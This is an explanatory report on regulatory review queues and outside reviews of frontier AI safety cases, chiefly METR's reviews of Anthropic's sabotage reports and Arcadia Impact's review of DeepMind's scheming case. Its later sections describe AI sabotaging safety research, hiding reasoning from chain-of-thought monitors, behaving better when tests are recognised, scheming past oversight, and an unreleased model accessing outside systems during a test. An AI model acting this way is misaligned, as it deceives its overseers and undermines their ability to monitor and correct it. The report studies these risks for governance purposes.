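Parliament created BSR after a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. In England, nobody may start building a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high until BSR approves the design, a stage called gateway 2. BSR must also approve the finished building before anyone moves in. The applicant has to show that the design complies with building regulations. This is not quite a safety case, but BSR's decision is as binding as accepting one would be.

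The regulation headed *Building control approval applications for HRB work or stage of HRB work* gives BSR 12 weeks to decide on a new building, or longer if the applicant agrees in writing. The limit for work on an existing tall building is eight weeks. The table gives the median time to approval and, in brackets, the share of decisions that were approvals.

| Period | New buildings | External repairs, such as replacing dangerous cladding | Internal refurbishment |
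|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43 weeks (39%) | – | – |
| November 2025 | – | 44 weeks (32%) | – |
| April to June 2026 | 22 weeks (89%) | 35 weeks (85%) | 28 weeks (73%) |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 weeks (95%) | 32 weeks (93%) | 30 weeks (91%) |

The August 2025 figures come from Housing Today (2026). The spring figures come from the Building Safety Regulator (2026), and those for the two autumns come from its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

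Two BSR managers explained the delays to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee in September 2025 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). For each application, BSR had to assemble a team from three or four organisations, including a building inspector and a fire specialist, ideally from the local area. This took six weeks, half the legal time limit for a new-building application, before anyone assessed the plans. BSR also received more applications than it had expected, and they were of worse quality and took more hours each. Then two other organisations stopped checking buildings, and 50 of their projects, some already finished, passed to BSR by law without any of the earlier assessment work.

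The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) decided in 2024 to hire more staff. Recruitment took six months, and it was another three months before the new staff's work led to more decisions. By August 2025, BSR was making 209 decisions a month, up from about 50 a year earlier. An AI regulator that responded to a surge this way would get its first extra decisions nine months later, when developers might already have replaced the models that caused the surge.

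Slow reviews can also leave people in danger. Tuahene (2025), in *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*, reported the committee's finding that BSR's delays were holding up safety upgrades and the removal of dangerous cladding. Residents had to live with the old cladding while BSR considered the plans for replacing it. The same could happen with AI if a developer needed acceptance before installing a better filter against misuse.

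For new buildings, BSR has since brought many of the specialists into a single unit, with a target of 13 weeks. It also wanted them to be able to phone an applicant's designers and ask what they meant. BSR had limited such contact because the Grenfell inquiry criticised officials who behaved like consultants to the builders they were supposed to check. Some of the time saved may therefore come from making reviewers less independent.

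The rise in approvals is hard to interpret. Applicants have probably learned what BSR wants, and BSR finds that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones. But BSR may also have become more lenient because ministers want more homes. The approval rate also leaves out applications that BSR returned as invalid or that applicants withdrew. Including them lowers the approval rate for new-building applications that left the queue between April and June 2026 from 89% to about 61%.

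### Why queues grow so quickly

Suppose a regulator has one team, which can finish 26 reviews a year. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision is:

average time in years = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of reviews the team can finish in a year and arrivals is the number of cases it receives in a year.

| Cases arriving each year | Share of capacity in use | Average time per case | Average number of cases in hand |
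|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 2 months | About 3 |
| 24 | 92% | 6 months | 12 |
| 25 | 96% | 1 year | 25 |

In every row, the team spends an average of two weeks on each case, and the rest of the time is waiting. The queue forms because cases arrive unevenly. If none arrives for a month, the team can't use the idle time to review next month's cases. If several arrive together, all but one must wait. With 20 cases a year, the team has room for six more, so it can clear three extra cases in about six months. With 25 a year, it has room for only one more, and clearing the same three takes about three years.

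The model assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, that a single team reviews them in order, and that nobody withdraws a case. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The result is a long-run average, so a new regulator with no backlog could review cases on time for a year or more before the delays appeared.

Real regulators depart from these assumptions in ways that can shorten or lengthen the wait. If every review took exactly two weeks, the average wait at 25 cases a year would fall from 50 weeks to 25, but it would rise if cases came in bunches. Applications to BSR for tall buildings rose from 17 in July 2026 to 64 in September because a new charge on developers was due to begin on 1 October. They then dropped to six. AI developers may bunch their releases too, since none wants to be far behind a rival.

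The formula works only while capacity exceeds arrivals. Otherwise the queue keeps growing until applicants give up or the regulator speeds up. In a 12-week period in early 2026, BSR received 769 applications and closed 610 (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). It roughly kept pace that spring, but then fell behind again. The construction data company BCIS counted 1,706 live applications on 5 October, up from 1,505 in late June (*Latest building control approval application data*, 2026).

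In the model, when 25 cases arrive a year, raising capacity from 26 to 28 cases a year would cut the average time from a year to four months. A regulator with a long queue may therefore need only a few more reviewers, provided it hires them before arrivals rise again.

Little's law is simpler and needs very few assumptions. The average number of open cases equals the number arriving each week multiplied by the average number of weeks each one stays open. BSR applied it to internal refurbishments in June 2026. With about 43 arrivals a week and a median of 28 weeks, it expected at least 1,200 open cases but had only 952, which implies an average stay of about 22 weeks. The likely reason for the gap is that BSR used the median for approvals, while 299 applications had left the queue as invalid or withdrawn, more than the 237 it had decided.

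### What regulators do when they are short of staff

By the end of June 2026, BSR had borrowed 493 people from other organisations to work on building applications alongside 152 of its own staff. The borrowed people included 125 structural engineers and 108 fire service professionals. Many of the 645 were part-time, and about 340 people worked in a typical week.

ONR can delay the start of an assessment. In September 2026 the government told it to assess the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy. ONR would begin only after it had arranged the timescale and resources, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). The government chooses which designs ONR should assess, which limits how many reach it. X-energy expects ONR to use documents and safety analyses that the American regulator has reviewed.

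Hiring would not fully solve ONR's problem. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes a skills shortage across the nuclear sector, so an engineer who joins ONR may leave a gap at a power station. ONR has given all its staff an AI assistant, which might help them find information in long documents, but they still have to judge that information themselves.

A regulator can also reject weak applications early. Philip White, BSR's former head, told the Lords that BSR could have rejected many of its applications far sooner. Early rejection frees reviewers for other applications, though some of the work returns when applicants submit better versions. It saves the most time if the regulator explains clearly what was missing.

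Delegation goes further, because the regulator lets people outside the agency make some findings on its behalf. They may be the applicant's own employees, who often know the product best.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated work to aircraft manufacturers for decades. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do everything itself. About 1,500 employees on Boeing's payroll could make findings for the FAA, supervised by an FAA office of just over 40 people.

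No airline could fly passengers on the 737 MAX until the FAA certified it in March 2017. By then the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The original design could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

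The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS did the same on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

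Investigators for a US House committee found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had raised some concerns inside the company but had not told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. These employees were in a worse position than QinetiQ's staff on the Nimrod project, because they could worry about losing their jobs, while QinetiQ risked losing a client.

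Certification was still legally binding, and the FAA could have refused it. But the people who could refuse it lacked information they needed, and some of the people who had it worked for Boeing. Outsiders couldn't tell the certificate from one the FAA had based entirely on its own work.

Delegation was only one cause. The FAA's own engineers could also have missed the danger if Boeing had given them outdated documents, and the FAA had delegated work on many earlier aircraft that had excellent safety records. When Congress changed the law in 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees. It also restricted the FAA from delegating work on new safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

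These protections require the FAA to have enough experts to recognise which features are new and critical. A regulator that delegates because it has few experts may find that difficult.

### How many models could an AI regulator review?

No government body has the staff to review every frontier model as thoroughly as ONR reviews a reactor. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and initial funding of about €46.5 million. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies also do other work, such as research and advising ministers.

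Developers release models quickly. Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). At that rate it would release about 30 a year, though those seven weeks may not be typical.

The outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case took about four person-months and covered one kind of risk from one model. As a rough estimate, suppose a regulator had 25 full-time reviewers and every model needed that much work on each of four risks. The reviewers could provide 300 person-months a year and each model would need 16, so they could review about 19 models a year. DeepMind alone would need more reviews than that at its recent rate, so the backlog would keep growing.

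This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Reviewers would get faster with practice and could skip parts of a case that had not changed since the previous model. But they would have more to do than the DeepMind reviewers, who worked mainly from a published paper and did not have to make a decision that might end up in court.

AI reviewers also have fewer settled rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus, and that most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems. An offshore assessor can compare a fire pump with established good practice, but an AI reviewer may first have to decide what a good test would look like, and two reviewers may reasonably disagree about that.

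More money would help, and a regulator could charge developers for reviews, as HSE and ONR do. Even a fee many times HSE's £8,000 would be small for a company that trains frontier models. Qualified reviewers are probably harder to find than the money to pay them, because developers want to hire them too.

### Reviewing only the changes that matter

Since a regulator can't review every new version of every model in full, it needs a way to reduce the load. An offshore operator needs a new acceptance only for a material change. For AI, it is hard to decide what to measure to tell whether a change is material. Suppose the law required a new review only when a developer used much more computing power to train a model. The developer in the invented case could then give its chat model web search and the ability to run code without triggering a review, because adding tools requires no large training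 run.

A threshold based on what the model can do would be better. But the developer would have to test the model to learn whether it had crossed the threshold, and would have a commercial reason to hope that it had not. Small changes can also add up, so an AI rule would need to count recent ones together, as the rail rules do. MCAS shows the risk of changes made during a review. The original version was fairly weak, and the FAA's certification engineers had already formed their view of it by the time Boeing had made it much stronger.

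### One safety case for a family of models

A single safety case could cover several related models. One ONR design assessment can already cover the same reactor at several sites. ONR's confirmation of a design lasts ten years, unless new information or a design change undermines it. X-energy and its partner Centrica plan a fleet of Xe-100 reactors totalling up to 6 gigawatts, so even a slow assessment of the design could save time overall.

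Models in one family may differ a lot, unlike reactors of one design, which are nearly identical. A safety case for a whole family would suit smaller and cheaper versions of an accepted model if they have no dangerous ability that the original lacked, but it would suit a more capable successor badly. Anthropic already reports on the risks of its models every few months. A regulator could review such reports instead of every release, but a new model might then be in use for some time before anyone outside the developer had examined it.

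Companies also have a reason to define an accepted family too broadly. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design first approved in 1967. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed, so it had a strong incentive to present MCAS as a minor addition to a familiar aircraft. An AI developer could save months by presenting a much stronger model as the latest member of an accepted family.

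### Agreeing changes in advance

Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without asking the FDA again.

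This moves the review earlier and lets one decision cover many updates. It works for the stroke software because the software keeps doing the same job, so the FDA and the company can agree beforehand on what would count as getting worse. A frontier model has no single job, and its developer could follow an approved plan for routine retraining and produce a model much better at finding flaws in other people's software. The model would pass if the plan had no test for that ability.

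A narrower plan could still be useful. A regulator might agree in advance to let a developer strengthen its filters or correct errors, as long as the underlying model stayed the same. That would also prevent a wait like the one for new cladding.

### Safety cases that update continuously

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposed connecting a safety case to measurements that the developer keeps collecting. Suppose a case assumes that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons. If the measured rate drops to 95%, software can identify every claim that depends on the filter, so the developer knows which parts of the argument to reconsider.

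The measurements warn only of problems that someone thought to measure. The filter might still block 99% of the requests in the developer's test after real users have found a way around it. Someone also has to investigate each warning, so a system that produces many could give the regulator more work instead of less.

If the accepted safety case changes every day, it also becomes less clear what the regulator has accepted. An offshore inspector can compare the crew's work with a fixed text, but an inspector at an AI developer would need dated copies of the case and a rule on which edits the developer may make without the regulator's approval. Writing that rule brings back the problem of defining a material change.

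### Acceptance that expires

According to HSE, an offshore safety case lasts for the lifetime of the installation but must be reviewed every five years, and revising it for a material change does not postpone that review. An AI regulator could be stricter and let each acceptance expire after six months. The developer would then have to seek acceptance again even if it believed nothing had changed, and the regulator could apply anything it had learned about testing in the meantime.

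But renewals join the same queue as new cases. Suppose a regulator accepts 20 new models a year, and each stays in use for two years. With six-month terms, every model needs three renewals, so the regulator eventually has 60 renewals a year as well as the 20 new models. Even if a renewal takes only a third as much work as a new case, the regulator's workload doubles.

When a renewal is late, the regulator also has to either make the developer switch off a model that hospitals and businesses rely on or extend the old acceptance without a review. Most regulators would probably extend it, and developers would soon learn to expect that.

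### Acceptance by default

A deadline could protect developers from indefinite delay if the law treated the regulator's silence as acceptance. American drug trials work roughly this way, since a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the FDA tells it to wait.

Such a rule gives the regulator a strong reason to work quickly, but it protects least when the regulator is busiest. In the invented case, a reviewer who was only halfway through the file on 1 June would have to find grounds for an objection in the half she had read, because staying silent would no longer prevent the release. The regulator's power to accept would in effect have become a power to prohibit. A developer could also gain by submitting a long and confusing case at a busy time, and the regulator might respond by refusing everything it could not finish before the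 deadline.

If BSR misses its deadline to decide on a tall building in England, the application is not approved by default. Unless the applicant has agreed to an extension, they have six weeks to ask the responsible government minister to decide instead. The housing ministry's guidance, *Non-determination applications for higher-risk buildings procedures*, says that the minister has no deadline and that the applicant cannot then return the case to BSR. The applicant may not start work in the meantime, so giving BSR a few more weeks will often look like the better choice.

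## What have outside reviews of frontier AI safety cases led to?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the risks of its models three times. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found faults that Anthropic corrected or that METR expected it to correct. None of the reviews delayed a release, because customers were already using the models when METR began.

| Review | Models covered | METR began | Final text | Time taken |
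|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 21 days |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | 6 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 52 days |

The October and March reviews dealt with "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. The model might quietly weaken safety research or leave a flaw in code for a later model to exploit. The May review dealt with the danger that AI could automate research in fields, including AI itself, where very fast progress might threaten international security.

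### How METR works

For the sabotage reviews, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its reports, including passages it had removed from the public versions. It also provided a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR could question staff in a shared chat channel.

METR checked the removed passages too. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Anthropic had marked every removal, and that most of the missing text concerned training methods that competitors could copy. Readers can't see that text, but they have an outside reviewer's word that Anthropic had reasonable grounds for removing it. The missing details on how Opus 4 compared with earlier models and with Opus 4.1 did matter to METR's conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic explained in the public version what kind of information it had given METR on these points.

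In 2025, METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the model had no abilities that appeared only with tools or settings METR had not seen. In the invented AI case, an honest response to this second assumption would have revealed that the developer had not tested the version with tools.

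Anthropic's answers remain confidential. METR wanted to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is a weak check, but the method is sensible because a misleading answer is harder to maintain if several people must independently give the same one.

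METR grades each problem it finds:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.
- A significant issue creates meaningful doubt about a particular claim, but METR does not think it affects the main conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion.

None of the three reviews reported a critical issue.

Because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could check each review before publication. This led to no changes in October. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. For both reviews in 2026, Anthropic could also veto publication, a power that METR wants to remove from future reviews.

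Anthropic never used the veto. It had allowed METR to tell people that the reviews were under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one had not been published. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, as QinetiQ's wish to keep its client may have done on the Nimrod project. But the May review was blunt enough to suggest that METR had not held back much.

### A wrong answer about training

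Anthropic (2025) called its first sabotage report a pilot and said it was not "load-bearing" under the company's safety policy. Anthropic did not need the report to justify keeping Opus 4 in use, and an unfavourable review would not have obliged the company to do anything.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complicated tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main concern was that a model could learn bad habits in training and act on them without planning. Evidence that Opus 4 was poor at complicated deception would not rule this out. METR still thought it unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

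The checklist led to a correction about the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer. Developers search this text for signs that something is wrong. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing what it does. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

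Nobody could have found this error by reading the public version, and Anthropic had evidently missed it too. The company also proposed steps to avoid such pressure when training later models, as METR had recommended. But the problem seems to have come back. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

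METR's earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while its final text listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's criticisms by then. The totals are only a rough measure of how many, because the final list included some new issues and METR had raised others only in conversation.

One significant remaining issue shows how much a reviewer depends on details. Anthropic had judged that sabotaging its safety research or tampering with its training data would be too complicated for Opus 4, but it had not explained how it reached that judgement. METR pointed out that the difficulty depends on the company's precautions. With none, existing models might succeed.

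### Evidence from after the release

Anthropic wrote its next sabotage report partly because it was getting harder to show that its models could not automate AI research. Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling this out now took more subjective judgement than the company would like, so it had promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it had more serious doubts about the argument than it had in October. The model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved better in them as a result. METR also knew of some fairly mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. And it thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence for an upper limit on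 what the model could do without human help.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from its assessment. This was one of four general claims supporting the conclusion that METR accepted, but METR recorded its agreement with the claim as "Uncertain".

METR asked more than two dozen questions, and not all of the answers reassured it. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about the model's capacity for covert behaviour, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

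Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the review of the original. That was a good choice, because a reader who saw only the final version would not know how much the reviewer had to correct.

METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Those weeks of use are decent evidence about the model's abilities, because many people were trying to get as much out of it as they could. They are weaker evidence about sabotage, because the damage might come much later.

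Nobody could have had this evidence before the release. If Anthropic had needed METR's opinion first, METR would have had to give a less confident opinion, ask for more experiments, or watch a smaller trial with selected users. An offshore regulator has the same difficulty with a new platform, but it can look at decades of experience with similar platforms.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months.

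METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely", which meant anything below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic was using it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

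Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result, because employees who had been too optimistic didn't get the same chance to reconsider.

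The reasoning also had a gap. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but AI could speed up research dramatically before full automation. For example, people might still choose the research direction while AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests showed limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research after months of public use.

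A British offshore assessor would probably have had to refuse a safety case with this fault, even if she had other reasons to believe the platform was safe. METR's grades reflect both the quality of the argument and how likely its conclusion is to be true. METR noted that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical. Someone who looked only at the grades could therefore think Anthropic's argument was stronger than it was.

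METR again published two versions of its review. The updated version left out one significant and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. Anthropic had not yet done so when METR finished the text.

By then Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the conclusion of METR's most critical review of the company did not cover. Mowshowitz described the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equivalent to several ordinary releases.

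### What the reviews changed

Nearly all the changes METR recorded were to the text of Anthropic's reports. HSE's notes on the early offshore safety cases also led mostly to changes in documents, but some led to expensive work on the platforms. METR's reviews describe nothing comparable. The closest is Anthropic's proposal to change how it trained later models.

Some of METR's recommendations would have required practical changes. In March it suggested that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. It also recommended that Anthropic create tests that could rule out dangerous abilities more rigorously than a survey. Anthropic had no duty to reply to each recommendation, and it may have acted on some of them without saying so.

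Anthropic later raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR had pointed out weaknesses in the earlier argument, but Anthropic's models had also become more capable, so the change can't be credited to METR alone.

The August report also disclosed the eleven-month lapse that the article's title refers to. METR's May review had not covered the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. The public can learn very little about the rest of a risk report from a favourable review of one part.

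### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has since made outside review compulsory for some of its risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. At least one outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version.

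A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if the missing information would keep a reader from judging whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

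Both conditions must hold. A heavily redacted report on a less capable model does not need outside review, and neither does a nearly complete report on a model that could replace the whole research staff. The second exemption makes some sense, because outsiders can examine the argument themselves if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it. But the August report was 186 pages long, and few people will check that much technical material without being asked.

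Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is highly capable, which is the kind of judgement METR found poorly supported in May. If Anthropic misjudges a model's abilities, it could skip the review that might have caught the mistake.

In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, gained the power to require a review even when the policy does not, and the right to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. That report covered a model that was somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released, and that the company planned to use only internally.

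The policy's rules on independence are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. They may see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. The policy contains no veto like the one in METR's pilot reviews.

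### When the reviewer arrives

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and make the final deployment decision. They then send the report to the board and the Trust. An outside reviewer must receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The executives may therefore decide before the reviewer has started reading the report.

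If a report depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, it also needs approval from the board and the Trust, but they don't have to wait for the outside review. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this order.

METR finished only one of its three reviews in less than 30 days, and it had already examined an earlier sabotage report before that review. Even a review finished on time can be out of date. The August report, published on 14 August, described Anthropic as it was on 15 July. A reviewer who received it on publication and took 30 days would have finished in mid-September, about two months after the date it described.

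The required review resembles an independent assessor's opinion, because someone outside the project gives a written judgement after Anthropic has checked for conflicts of interest. But executives don't have to wait for the opinion or explain why they disagree with it, so the review is advisory. British rail companies must wait for the opinion and explain any disagreement, and Anthropic could adopt the same rules without a change in the law.

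Anthropic could also weaken its existing rules. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and its board can approve further changes after consulting the Trust. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the risk reports for making the company more transparent, but noted that they still rely largely on its self-reporting.

The system Anthropic recommends for the industry would be much closer to acceptance than its own policy is. Anthropic suggests that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

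### Reviewing DeepMind from the outside

Arcadia Impact, which runs a volunteer taskforce on AI governance, wrote the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its reviewers had much less access than METR had. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on the draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people were monitoring it. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

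According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns. The team then worked out how the model might cause harm and compared the results with DeepMind's assumptions. Two reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for reasons it might fail, then criticised each other's work. The team also argued for the opposite conclusion to see how convincing a case they could make.

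The most important objection was to the claim about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, and gave two counterexamples in which nobody was trying to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes.

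These examples show that someone with the right access can do great damage with a single change. The CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion or 100 deaths, but the Knight Capital loss does not. DeepMind therefore could not rule out severe harm just by showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at being stealthy, though neither example shows that the model was dangerous.

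The reviewers also noted that DeepMind's case might not stay valid for long. A model's lack of situational awareness would support the safety argument, but developers are trying to improve this ability because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observations would invalidate it.

With so little access, the team could find faults in the reasoning but not in DeepMind's unpublished records. It could not have discovered an error like the one about Anthropic's training, which emerged only because METR asked follow-up questions. But the team did not have to give up control over publication in exchange for confidential evidence.

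*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) also relied on public evidence to examine Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion, but found that it depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. They were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of this risk before the release.

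### What other developers do

In early 2026 METR made its own risk assessment instead of reviewing a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence to let METR publish, but had no editorial control over the public report (METR, 2026).

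This helps with a weakness of reviewing a company's own document, where the company chooses the questions. It also makes developers easier to compare. But the companies took part voluntarily and did not have to act on METR's findings.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What the reviewers could see | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Anthropic | Unpublished evidence and answers to questions | Advisory |
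| Review required by Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Almost the entire report | Advisory |
| Arcadia Impact's review of DeepMind | The reviewers themselves | Published documents | Advisory |
| METR's assessment of four developers | METR, with the developers' agreement | Internal models and unpublished evidence | Advisory |

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI also has outside domain experts and independent evaluators test its safeguards and advise its internal safety groups. This review is advisory too, and testing a safeguard is a narrower job than judging the whole argument that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

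Written commitments to outside review have often been vague. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that each stated an intention to explore ways of holding the company to its policy, such as oversight by third parties or boards. A company could consider such oversight and decide against it without breaking that commitment.

Developers sometimes stop work for safety reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety rules and tightening controls on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test.

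## What can governments require or block before an AI release?

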